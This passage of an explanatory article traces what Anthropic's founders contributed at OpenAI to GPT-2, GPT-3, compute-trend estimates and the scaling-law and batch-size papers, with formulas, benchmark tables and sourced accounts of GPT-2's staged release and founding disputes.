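# What Anthropic's founders did on GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI, and whether it spread the knowledge of how to build large models

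## Who were the OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic, and what were they scaling?

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company, best known for its Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded it at the start of 2021. Most of them had spent their last years at OpenAI trying to improve language models by making them larger. That work produced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, along with a paper on "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows.

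Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements over AI safety. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, whose account the Greek newspaper To Vima carried, also found quarrels over power and credit. Anthropic went on to build large models of its own, and International Business Times' *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes* gives it a market value of about $1.76 trillion after its first day on the Nasdaq in November 2026. This history raises the question of whether people who worried about powerful AI also brought it on sooner, and whether they spread the knowledge of how to build it.

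### What it means to scale a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Their main dataset, text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, contained about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. The letter D stands for the number of training tokens.

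The network contains parameters, adjustable numbers whose count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to more text.

The loss is the average error of these forecasts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a chance of about one in twenty, and at a loss of 2, about one in seven. A lower loss is better, but no model will reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will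 write next.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For each token, training requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimate the compute for a training run as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. They report it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. By this formula, training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens takes about 2.4 petaflop/s-days.

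Scaling a model means raising N, D and C while leaving its design mostly unchanged. OpenAI used the Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. It is a stack of similar layers, and engineers can enlarge it by adding layers or by widening them, so that each layer uses more numbers to represent a token. The parameter count is roughly 12 × layers × width². GPT-2 had 48 layers with a width of 1,600, which gives about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 96 layers with a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion; the official figure of 175 billion includes some parameters that the formula leaves out. Doubling the number of layers and making them nearly eight times as wide therefore made the model well over a hundred times larger.

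Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They describe their method as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. They also list models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that came from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so OpenAI was not the only organisation making Transformers bigger.

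### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | Dario Amodei joins OpenAI |
| 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1, with about 100 million parameters |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| January 2020 | Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues publish the scaling-law paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Amodei and several colleagues are leaving |
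| January or February 2021 | Anthropic begins |

The last row is vague because the sources differ on the launch month. International Business Times says the founders launched the company in January, while Observer says February. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* puts the launch four weeks after the December departures, which makes January more likely.

### The founders' posts at OpenAI

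The job titles below come from OpenAI's (2020) departure notice, Hagey and Jin, The New Indian Express, Observer, and Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. McCandlish and Mann are described by their research because the two 2020 papers give their affiliation but not their job titles.

| Name | Post at OpenAI | Main work there |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Research director, then vice president of research | Set research direction with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; ran a safety team and a scaling-law team |
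| Daniela Amodei | Engineering manager and vice president of people, later vice president of safety and policy | Management; co-led the language project for a time |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant, while a professor at Johns Hopkins University | Scaling laws; GPT-3 |
| Tom Brown | Technical staff in 2016; research engineering lead from 2018, after a spell at Google | GPT-3; software for training large models |
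| Sam McCandlish | Researcher | Scaling laws; GPT-3 |
| Jack Clark | Strategy and communications from 2016, later policy director | Policy |
| Chris Olah | Member of technical staff from 2018 | Interpretability |
| Benjamin Mann | Researcher | GPT-3 |

Not all of the founders worked on scaling. Olah worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what the parts of a trained network compute, and Clark, a former technology journalist, worked on policy. It is therefore too loose to say that "Anthropic's founders built GPT-3", and the GPT-3 paper's author list is not enough to establish which of them did. Five of the seven founders are among its 31 authors, including Clark. Daniela Amodei is not, although Hagey and Jin report that she had been co-leading OpenAI's language project with Alec Radford, whom they credit with laying the groundwork for the GPT series.

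Sources give Dario Amodei different degrees of credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's notice thanks him for "collaborating with the team to build GPT‑2 and GPT‑3", while the biography in Business Roundtable's *Dario Amodei* says that he "led the development" of both as vice president of research. The second account also has a problem with dates. According to Hagey and Jin, he asked for the vice-presidency in 2019, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board about it in November of that year. Most or all of the work on GPT-2 must therefore have taken place while he was research director, though he may well have led it from that post.

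Many of the founders had known one another for years. The New Indian Express, citing the New York Times, says that Kaplan and Olah shared a house with the Amodeis before any of them worked at OpenAI. Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, an Israeli profile of the seven, cites a talk in which Daniela Amodei said that Brown and McCandlish had been flatmates, and that she and her brother had managed the other founders at OpenAI. It also reports that Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together in physics at Stanford. These ties matter because a group that already works together can carry its way of working to a new company more easily than strangers could.

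### How many left, and who counts as a founder

OpenAI's notice refers to Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*, a Wall Street Journal profile in Mint, says that he and six others left in December 2020. But Hagey and Jin, also writing for the Journal, say that the two Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees".

Counting the founders separately from everyone who left OpenAI explains most of the gap. On the forum LessWrong, commenters in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* collected names as the news came out. They listed the Amodeis, Clark, Olah, Brown, McCandlish, Mann, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, with departure dates in January and February 2021 for the last two. The dates are uncertain because they come from forum comments, some of which rely on LinkedIn profiles. Adding Kaplan, whom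 the thread does not mention, brings the total to eleven, a little short of Hagey and Jin's count but well above seven.

Anthropic formally identified its co-founders in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its share offering. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a special share gives the co-founders joint control of just over half the votes on most matters. It names seven people behind that share: the two Amodeis, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Mann is not among them, but others introduce him as a co-founder, so some lists have eight.

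Who held the title of founder hardly matters to the spread of knowledge. Mann was a joint first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Henighan ran some of the experiments in the scaling-law paper. If the thread's list is right, five of the scaling-law paper's ten authors and eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 had left OpenAI by the end of February 2021, counting Kaplan in both groups. Radford and Sutskever, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, were not among them.

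Sources disagree about whether Kaplan was an OpenAI employee. Both 2020 papers list him under both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal profile in Mint says he worked for OpenAI as a research consultant in 2019, and the Mexican magazine Expansión says he also consulted on GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes all seven founders as former OpenAI employees. Mint's article on the shareholdings seems to place his OpenAI work straight after a research post that ended in 2013, which can't be right, because OpenAI didn't exist until two years later. Kaplan most likely kept his professorship and worked for OpenAI part-time from 2019.

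One of the two people who led the scaling-law study was a physicist who held a university job. OpenAI therefore never had his expertise entirely to itself, and leaving the company was less of a break for him than for Brown or McCandlish.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that Anthropic's founders spread the knowledge of how to build large models may mean any of three things, and each needs separate evidence.

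They may mean that the founders sped up scaling while still at OpenAI. That would be true only if OpenAI would have built its large models later, or built smaller ones, without them. The founders' names on the papers don't establish this, since Radford and Sutskever might have led the laboratory in the same direction anyway.

They may mean that OpenAI's publications and products spread the knowledge. That could be true even if the founders had contributed nothing special and had all stayed at OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas. Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, the width and the learning rate for eight sizes of model, and OpenAI began selling access to its models soon after introducing GPT-3. The founders share responsibility for the papers with their co-authors, but the decision to sell access was the company's.

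Or they may mean that the departure itself spread the knowledge further. Both papers were public at least seven months before OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving, so the departure didn't reveal anything printed in them. But the founders could take tacit knowledge with them, such as how to keep a large training run from failing, which is hard to write down and spreads mainly when people move. They could also start a second company able to use it. How much that added depends on how soon Google, Microsoft and others would have learned the same things on their own.

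## What did they contribute up to GPT-2?

Nearly all the evidence from before GPT-2 concerns one founder, Dario Amodei. He came to believe that larger models trained on more data would keep improving, apparently through his work on speech recognition before he joined OpenAI.

### Speech recognition at Baidu

In 2015 Amodei was working at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a system that turned recorded English or Mandarin into text. Earlier speech recognisers chained many hand-built components. The Baidu team replaced most of them with a single neural network trained directly on recordings paired with transcripts.

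They trained the same network on random samples of different sizes from 11,940 hours of English speech to see how much the amount of data mattered. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words per hundred words spoken.

| Hours of training speech | Error on ordinary recordings | Error on noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
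| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The team called this a power law, with the error proportional to H^−0.22, where H is the number of hours of data. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about 40%. Their figures fit the rule only roughly. Going from 120 to 1,200 hours cut the error on ordinary recordings by 53%, but going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut it by 39%, whereas a single power law would give the same percentage cut both times. Larger networks also helped. For one type of network, going from 18 million to 100 million parameters reduced the error from 10.6% to 7.8%.

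According to Kevin Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, Amodei concluded from his experiments at Baidu and elsewhere that much of the improvement he saw had come from adding data and compute and training for longer.

Amodei's name comes first on Deep Speech 2 only because its 34 authors are listed alphabetically. All of them could see the same table, and Deep Speech 2 states that exploiting scale had been "central to the success of the field thus far". Baidu published a broader study of the pattern in 2017. The observation was therefore not Amodei's alone, but he was willing to generalise it further than the others.

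### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei moved from Baidu to Google and then, in mid-2016, to OpenAI. According to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, he stayed up late there with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, training AI agents to play video games. He also wrote his colleagues a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI never published it, but Roose quotes several passages.

Most researchers at the time built a separate system, with its own special methods, for each problem, such as translation or speech. Amodei thought this was too clever. He argued that intelligent behaviour comes mainly from "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity", which takes shape as it trains in a rich environment.

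He compared the process to making a snowflake. Nobody can assemble one from bits of ice with tweezers, but one will form under the right conditions. The laws of physics stand for the training target, the raw material stands for compute, and the size of the chamber stands for the number of parameters. Temperature, pressure and humidity stand for technical choices such as the network's shape, and the waiting time stands for the amount of experience the model gets. These few conditions are the only useful control a researcher has over the result.

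Amodei took the same view of safety. He thought it better to get the broad conditions right and let the model learn what was safe. Some researchers, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, instead wanted to engineer elaborate protocols to keep AI systems from misbehaving.

Roose suggests that the memo "may have started the AI race" because it led OpenAI to scale up its language models. Several early employees told him that it had persuaded them that scale mattered more than they had assumed. That is reasonable evidence that the memo influenced people at OpenAI, but it rests on memories of an unpublished document, and Amodei declined to comment on it.

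His own recollection also weakens the link to language models. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular" and mentioned robotics and game-playing among other work at the time. He dated the memo to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it. Both can't be right, because OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. The date matters a little because a memo from 2017 would have anticipated OpenAI's turn to large language models, while one from 2018 might partly have been a response to Radford's results.

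Like Amodei, Ilya Sutskever was a senior person at OpenAI who believed in scale. He had co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that led much of the field to train large networks on graphics chips.

### Measuring the growth of compute

In May 2018 Amodei and a colleague, Danny Hernandez, published figures on compute, one of the memo's ingredients. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), they estimated how much arithmetic had gone into training fifteen well-known systems since 2012, choosing systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had disclosed enough to allow an estimate.

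They had two methods, and Deep Speech 2 shows how both work. The first was to count operations. The network performed about 98 million multiplications for each fiftieth of a second of audio. It trained on 12,000 hours of audio 20 times over, or about 43 billion of these fiftieth-of-a-second steps. Multiplying the number of steps by the multiplications per step, and then by six for the same reasons as in C ≈ 6ND, gives about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, or 0.30 petaflop/s-days.

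The second method started from the hardware. Baidu had used 16 graphics chips for five days. Each could in theory perform 6 trillion operations a second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed the chips had achieved half of that. This gives about 0.25 petaflop/s-days, close to the first answer. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough because the systems they compared differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

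The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. It doubled about 18 times in a little over five years, or once every 3.4 months. The first version of this estimate gave 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

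Amodei and Hernandez measured what went into the systems but not how much the systems improved. They wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but they had no formula for the improvement. The later scaling-law papers were an attempt to supply one. They also warned that such growth might continue, and argued that people should therefore start working on safety and misuse straight away. They thanked Jack Clark in the acknowledgements.

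The trend has continued, but at a slower rate. Two months after the analysis appeared, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at the original rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI's own figures support his point. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. At the original growth rate and constant prices, the cost of a machine would have risen from $5 million to $1 trillion in about five years.

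With more systems and data up to 2022, the doubling time since 2012 is about 5.7 months. Over four years, that multiplies compute by about 340, compared with about 18,000 at Amodei and Hernandez's rate of doubling every 3.4 months. They were right that compute would keep growing much faster than Moore's law, the old rule that chips double in capacity about every two years, but anyone who had planned around their exact rate would have greatly overestimated the growth.

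### Radford's GPT-1

None of this work was about language models. OpenAI's work on them began with Alec Radford, who wrote the 2018 GPT-1 paper with Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever, none of whom later co-founded Anthropic.

To make GPT-1, Radford and his co-authors first trained a Transformer to predict the next token in ordinary text, then trained it more briefly on labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage. Researchers had previously tended to build a new network for each task on top of what a language model had learned. GPT-1 was evidence that they could instead keep one network and adjust it for each task. Radford had also found in 2017 that a language model could classify writing as positive or negative with almost no labelled examples.

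GPT-1 attracted little notice, according to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, but it led the company to give Radford more computing power. Hao reports that his work then converged with a project of Amodei's. One of Amodei's teams had used human feedback to train a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something closer to real human values, but GPT-1 was too weak to hold a meaningful conversation. In Hao's account, Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models.

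### What GPT-2 changed

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, announced the result in February 2019. They kept GPT-1's design with a few adjustments, and doubled the length of text that the model could take into account, from 512 to 1,024 tokens. They trained four sizes:

| Layers | Width | Parameters as the paper gave them | Parameters as OpenAI later gave them |
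|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million |
| 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million |
| 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 774 million |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1.542 billion | about 1.5 billion |

The later parameter counts for the smaller models appear to be correct. The formula 12 × layers × width² gives 85 million parameters for the smallest, and storing 768 numbers for each of its 50,257 tokens adds about 39 million, for a total of 124 million. The smallest model was the same size as GPT-1. Only the largest, which was more than ten times bigger, was originally called GPT-2.

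The training data changed as much as the model's size. Earlier researchers had mostly trained language models on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted as much variety as possible, but they found that the huge public archives of web pages were full of unintelligible text. Instead, they collected the pages behind 45 million links posted on Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. They removed duplicates, and all of Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

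They wanted variety because web pages happen to contain examples of many tasks, such as a French sentence followed by its translation or a question followed by its answer. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so helped it predict the text. They tested this "zero-shot", without training the model further on any of the tasks.

Some of their tests directly measured how well the model predicted text, using perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

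| Test | Smallest model | Largest model | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 46.0% | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing noun in a children's book | 87.7% | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Missing name in a children's book | 83.4% | 89.1% | 82.3% |
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank | 65.9 | 35.8 | 46.5 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| Perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark | 75.2 | 42.2 | 21.8 |

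The largest model beat the best earlier result on seven of eight such datasets. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, probably because its makers had shuffled the sentences, which destroyed the longer context that GPT-2 relied on. The LAMBADA score depended on a filter that stopped the model from choosing very common words. Without it, accuracy was 52.7%.

GPT-2's results on practical tasks were much weaker. It scored 55 on a test of conversational reading comprehension, where people score 89. That matched or beat three of the four standard systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model, but the best systems of the time answered 30 to 50%. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, GPT-2 wrote summaries, but they scored barely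 higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

Translation surprised them most, because they had filtered out non-English pages and found only 10 megabytes of French left in the data. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. They prompted it by putting example pairs of English and French sentences before the sentence they wanted translated, and did something similar for the factual questions. The GPT-2 paper called this zero-shot, but it is few-shot learning, the method that gave the GPT-3 paper its title a year later.

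Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 was still "far from use-able" for practical purposes. Their more important finding for OpenAI's next step was that even the largest model underfitted its data. A model with too much capacity for its data starts to memorise, so it does better on text it has trained on than on text it hasn't seen. GPT-2 did about equally well on both, and its performance on both improved with model size. Its predictions on unseen text were also still getting better when training stopped, so a larger model or a longer training run would probably do better. OpenAI had no sign yet of where the improvement would end.

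### Who deserves the credit?

The GPT-2 paper lists six authors, in the order Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Amodei and Sutskever. Amodei is the only one who went on to co-found Anthropic. A note marks Radford and Wu as equal contributors, and Amodei and Sutskever as equal to each other. In machine learning, the people who did most of the direct work are usually listed first and those who supervised it last. By that convention, Radford and Wu did the most to make GPT-2, and Amodei and Sutskever shared the senior role.

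Hao gives Amodei and his safety researchers a more direct role, saying they trained the larger models. The author list only weakly supports this, since it doesn't include Brown and McCandlish, who were at OpenAI by then or soon afterwards. But author lists often leave out people who provided software or management.

Daniela Amodei may be an example of this. Hagey and Jin report that she co-led the language project with Radford. They also report that Greg Brockman wanted to join it and Dario Amodei wanted to keep him out. Daniela told Brockman he couldn't work on it, and when Sam Altman asked her to find a compromise, she offered to step down rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, her brother then listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Brockman stayed off the project. To Vima's account relies on interviews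 with people close to both sides of a bitter dispute, so its details need some caution. If it is broadly right, the Amodeis had the power to decide who worked on OpenAI's language models, but it doesn't follow that they designed the models.

Google employees also helped with the training infrastructure. In their acknowledgements, Radford and colleagues thank a long list of them, including Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. So some of the practical skill behind GPT-2 came from people at a rival company, who still had that skill after the project ended.

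Radford has the best claim to having come up with the idea, and he and Wu to having carried it out. Dario Amodei most likely contributed by making it a priority and pressing for larger models, but Sutskever was just as senior, had backed GPT-1 from the start and also believed in scale. The evidence supports the claim that Amodei helped lead GPT-2, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have stayed with small models without him.

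### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI instead released the model's four sizes over nine months.

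| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The GPT-2 paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models; part of WebText |
| August | 774 million | First version of the follow-up report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Clark had a large part in it. He is listed third on the follow-up report, whose authors ranked themselves by contribution, and he spoke about GPT-2 at the Global Engagement Center, a US government office that dealt with foreign propaganda. Amanda Askell, who also left OpenAI around the time Anthropic began, is listed fourth. Dario Amodei's part in the decision is harder to establish. He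 was research director and co-wrote the original paper, but not the report.

During those nine months OpenAI monitored online forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, though few had the skill to do it and the talk had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse in public forums, but they warned that they would have had little chance of spotting misuse by a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

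The tests gave more cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University picked out the most readable of GPT-2's news stories and showed them to readers. The readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real New York Times articles. A simple detection program could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy, but the largest model's with only 74%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's better detector reached about 95%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that its output came to reflect the ideology fairly quickly.

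Meanwhile, other people were building the model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but he decided not to after talking to researchers. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version, partly to show that it could be done. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already built Grover, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news.

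The imitation lag, the time a second team needs to reproduce a published result, was about six months for GPT-2, and students did the work. Gokaslan and Cohen's model came out roughly three months before OpenAI released the original. The replicas may not have been as good as GPT-2, but their makers didn't need to hire anyone from OpenAI, because the paper gave the number of layers, the width and a way to rebuild the dataset. The comparison is weaker evidence of how soon anyone would have trained such a model if OpenAI had never announced one. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure how quickly other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems.

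By November they had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and anyone determined enough could reproduce it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release caused argument at the time and that some researchers still recommended the method. The staged release produced useful tests, but it did little to stop others from building large models, because OpenAI had withheld the finished model while publishing most of the instructions.

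### The demonstration to Bill Gates

GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money. In early 2019 Microsoft was considering an investment, and by Hao's account chief executive Satya Nadella, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and other executives already favoured one. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was the holdout. Neither OpenAI's programs for playing the video game Dota 2 nor its robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube had excited him. He wanted a model that could help with research by reading books, grasping scientific ideas and answering questions.

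GPT-2 couldn't do that, but it could produce rough summaries and answer some questions. A few OpenAI researchers thought a larger version, trained to do something closer to what Gates had asked for, might win him over. In April 2019 they flew to Seattle and showed him one. Hao writes that the demonstration swayed Gates just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

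By her account, GPT-2 was part of the reason Microsoft invested, though probably not the main one, since its chief executive was already in favour. Nobody has established whether the company would have invested despite Gates's doubts. The deal changed what OpenAI could attempt next, because it came with a new supercomputer containing ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

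## What did their scaling-law papers show, and what did they get wrong?

A computer with ten thousand chips trains a model faster only if the chips can share the work. Three of Anthropic's founders had studied that problem before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, December 2018) offered a way to predict how many chips could usefully share a training run. The paper lists Kaplan under both OpenAI and Johns Hopkins, so he was working with OpenAI slightly before 2019, the year the Wall Street Journal gives.

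### The gradient noise scale

A training program usually adjusts a model after each batch of examples rather than after every example. For each example in the batch, it calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the loss, then it averages the results. The average is an estimate of the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of the adjustment for each parameter. Engineers can split a batch among many chips, so a larger batch lets them use more chips at once.

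But a batch can be too large. The true gradient, G, is the gradient averaged over all the data, and each batch gives an estimate of it. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each adjustment nearly twice as useful. Once the batch is so large that the estimate is already close to G, doubling it again doubles the arithmetic for almost no benefit.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei located the turning point at what they called the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form it is

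B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. The term tr(Σ) measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next: it is the variance for each parameter, added up over all the parameters. Averaging over B examples divides this variance by B, so when the batch is as large as the noise scale, the estimate contains as much noise as signal. The best reduction in loss that a single adjustment can achieve is then

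progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

Suppose the noise scale is 1 million tokens. A batch of 100,000 tokens achieves 9% of the maximum progress per step, and a batch of 200,000 achieves 17%, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. A batch of 10 million achieves 91%, and doubling it only raises that to 95%. An engineer can measure the noise scale with almost no extra computation during a run that already uses several chips, and can then judge whether more chips would help.

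Over a whole training run, the choice of batch size trades time against compute:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of training steps needed to reach a given loss, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The "critical batch size" is E_min / S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples, which is a reasonable compromise between the two.

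The derivation rests on what McCandlish and colleagues called "many unfounded assumptions", so the experiments matter more than the theory. They tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, Atari games and Dota 2, for which OpenAI's Dota team took the measurements. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 for a small image model to at least 10 million for the full version of Dota 2. The noise scale predicted it to within roughly a factor of ten, which is loose but useful when critical batch sizes differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

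They also found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls, and that it depends on a model's size only because larger models reach a lower loss. Better language models should therefore be able to use more chips. Their only evidence from language came from a single-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Kaplan and colleagues later found the same pattern in Transformers, where the critical batch size doubled with every 13% fall in loss.

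### Who did the work on the scaling laws?

The scaling-law paper of January 2020 credits individual work much more clearly than the GPT-2 paper. According to its contribution note, Kaplan and McCandlish, whom the author list marks as equal contributors, led the research. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the optimised Transformer. Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford put together the text datasets. Tom Henighan ran the LSTM experiments, and Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". The acknowledgements thank Clark and Olah, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts.

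Two future founders of Anthropic therefore led the study, a third helped write its software and a fourth supervised it. The fast code and large dataset they relied on came partly from colleagues who did not found Anthropic.

### How loss depends on size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. They varied the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

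They measured the effect of one factor at a time while keeping the others plentiful. In each case the loss followed a power law, and Baidu's speech-recognition errors had roughly followed one too.

| Ingredient in short supply | Fitted formula for the loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
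| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

The third formula applies when the engineer divides the compute optimally between parameters and data, and uses batches small enough to waste none of it. The first formula predicts a loss of about 2.83 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and about 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. The larger model typically gives the right token a 10% chance, compared with 6% for the smaller one.

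These gains were small for such large increases in size, but they were very regular. The trend held as parameters grew a millionfold and compute a hundred-millionfold. A laboratory could therefore train a series of cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate how well an expensive model would do before paying for it. Amodei and Hernandez had no formula for doing this in 2018.

The model's shape made little difference to its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers, so engineers could choose the shape that ran best on their chips. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, where a model has to use more of the preceding text.

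A single formula covers cases where both parameters and data are limited:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

In the joint fit, α_N is 0.076, α_D is 0.103, N_c is 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c is 1.8 × 10^13. The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. Whichever is larger limits the model's performance more. With unlimited data, for example, increasing the model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters cuts the loss by 16%. With only 230 million tokens, the same increase cuts the loss by less than 2%, because the second term dominates and the larger model mostly overfits. To keep overfitting small, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data.

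The formula fitted well except on the very smallest datasets. They chose its form because it behaved sensibly at the extremes and matched the measurements, and didn't derive it from any theory of why language models improve.

### How to spend a compute budget

A laboratory usually knows how much compute it can afford and has to decide how to use it. Since C ≈ 6ND, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens for the same compute. Kaplan and his co-authors looked for the best split by studying how the loss fell during training:

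L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

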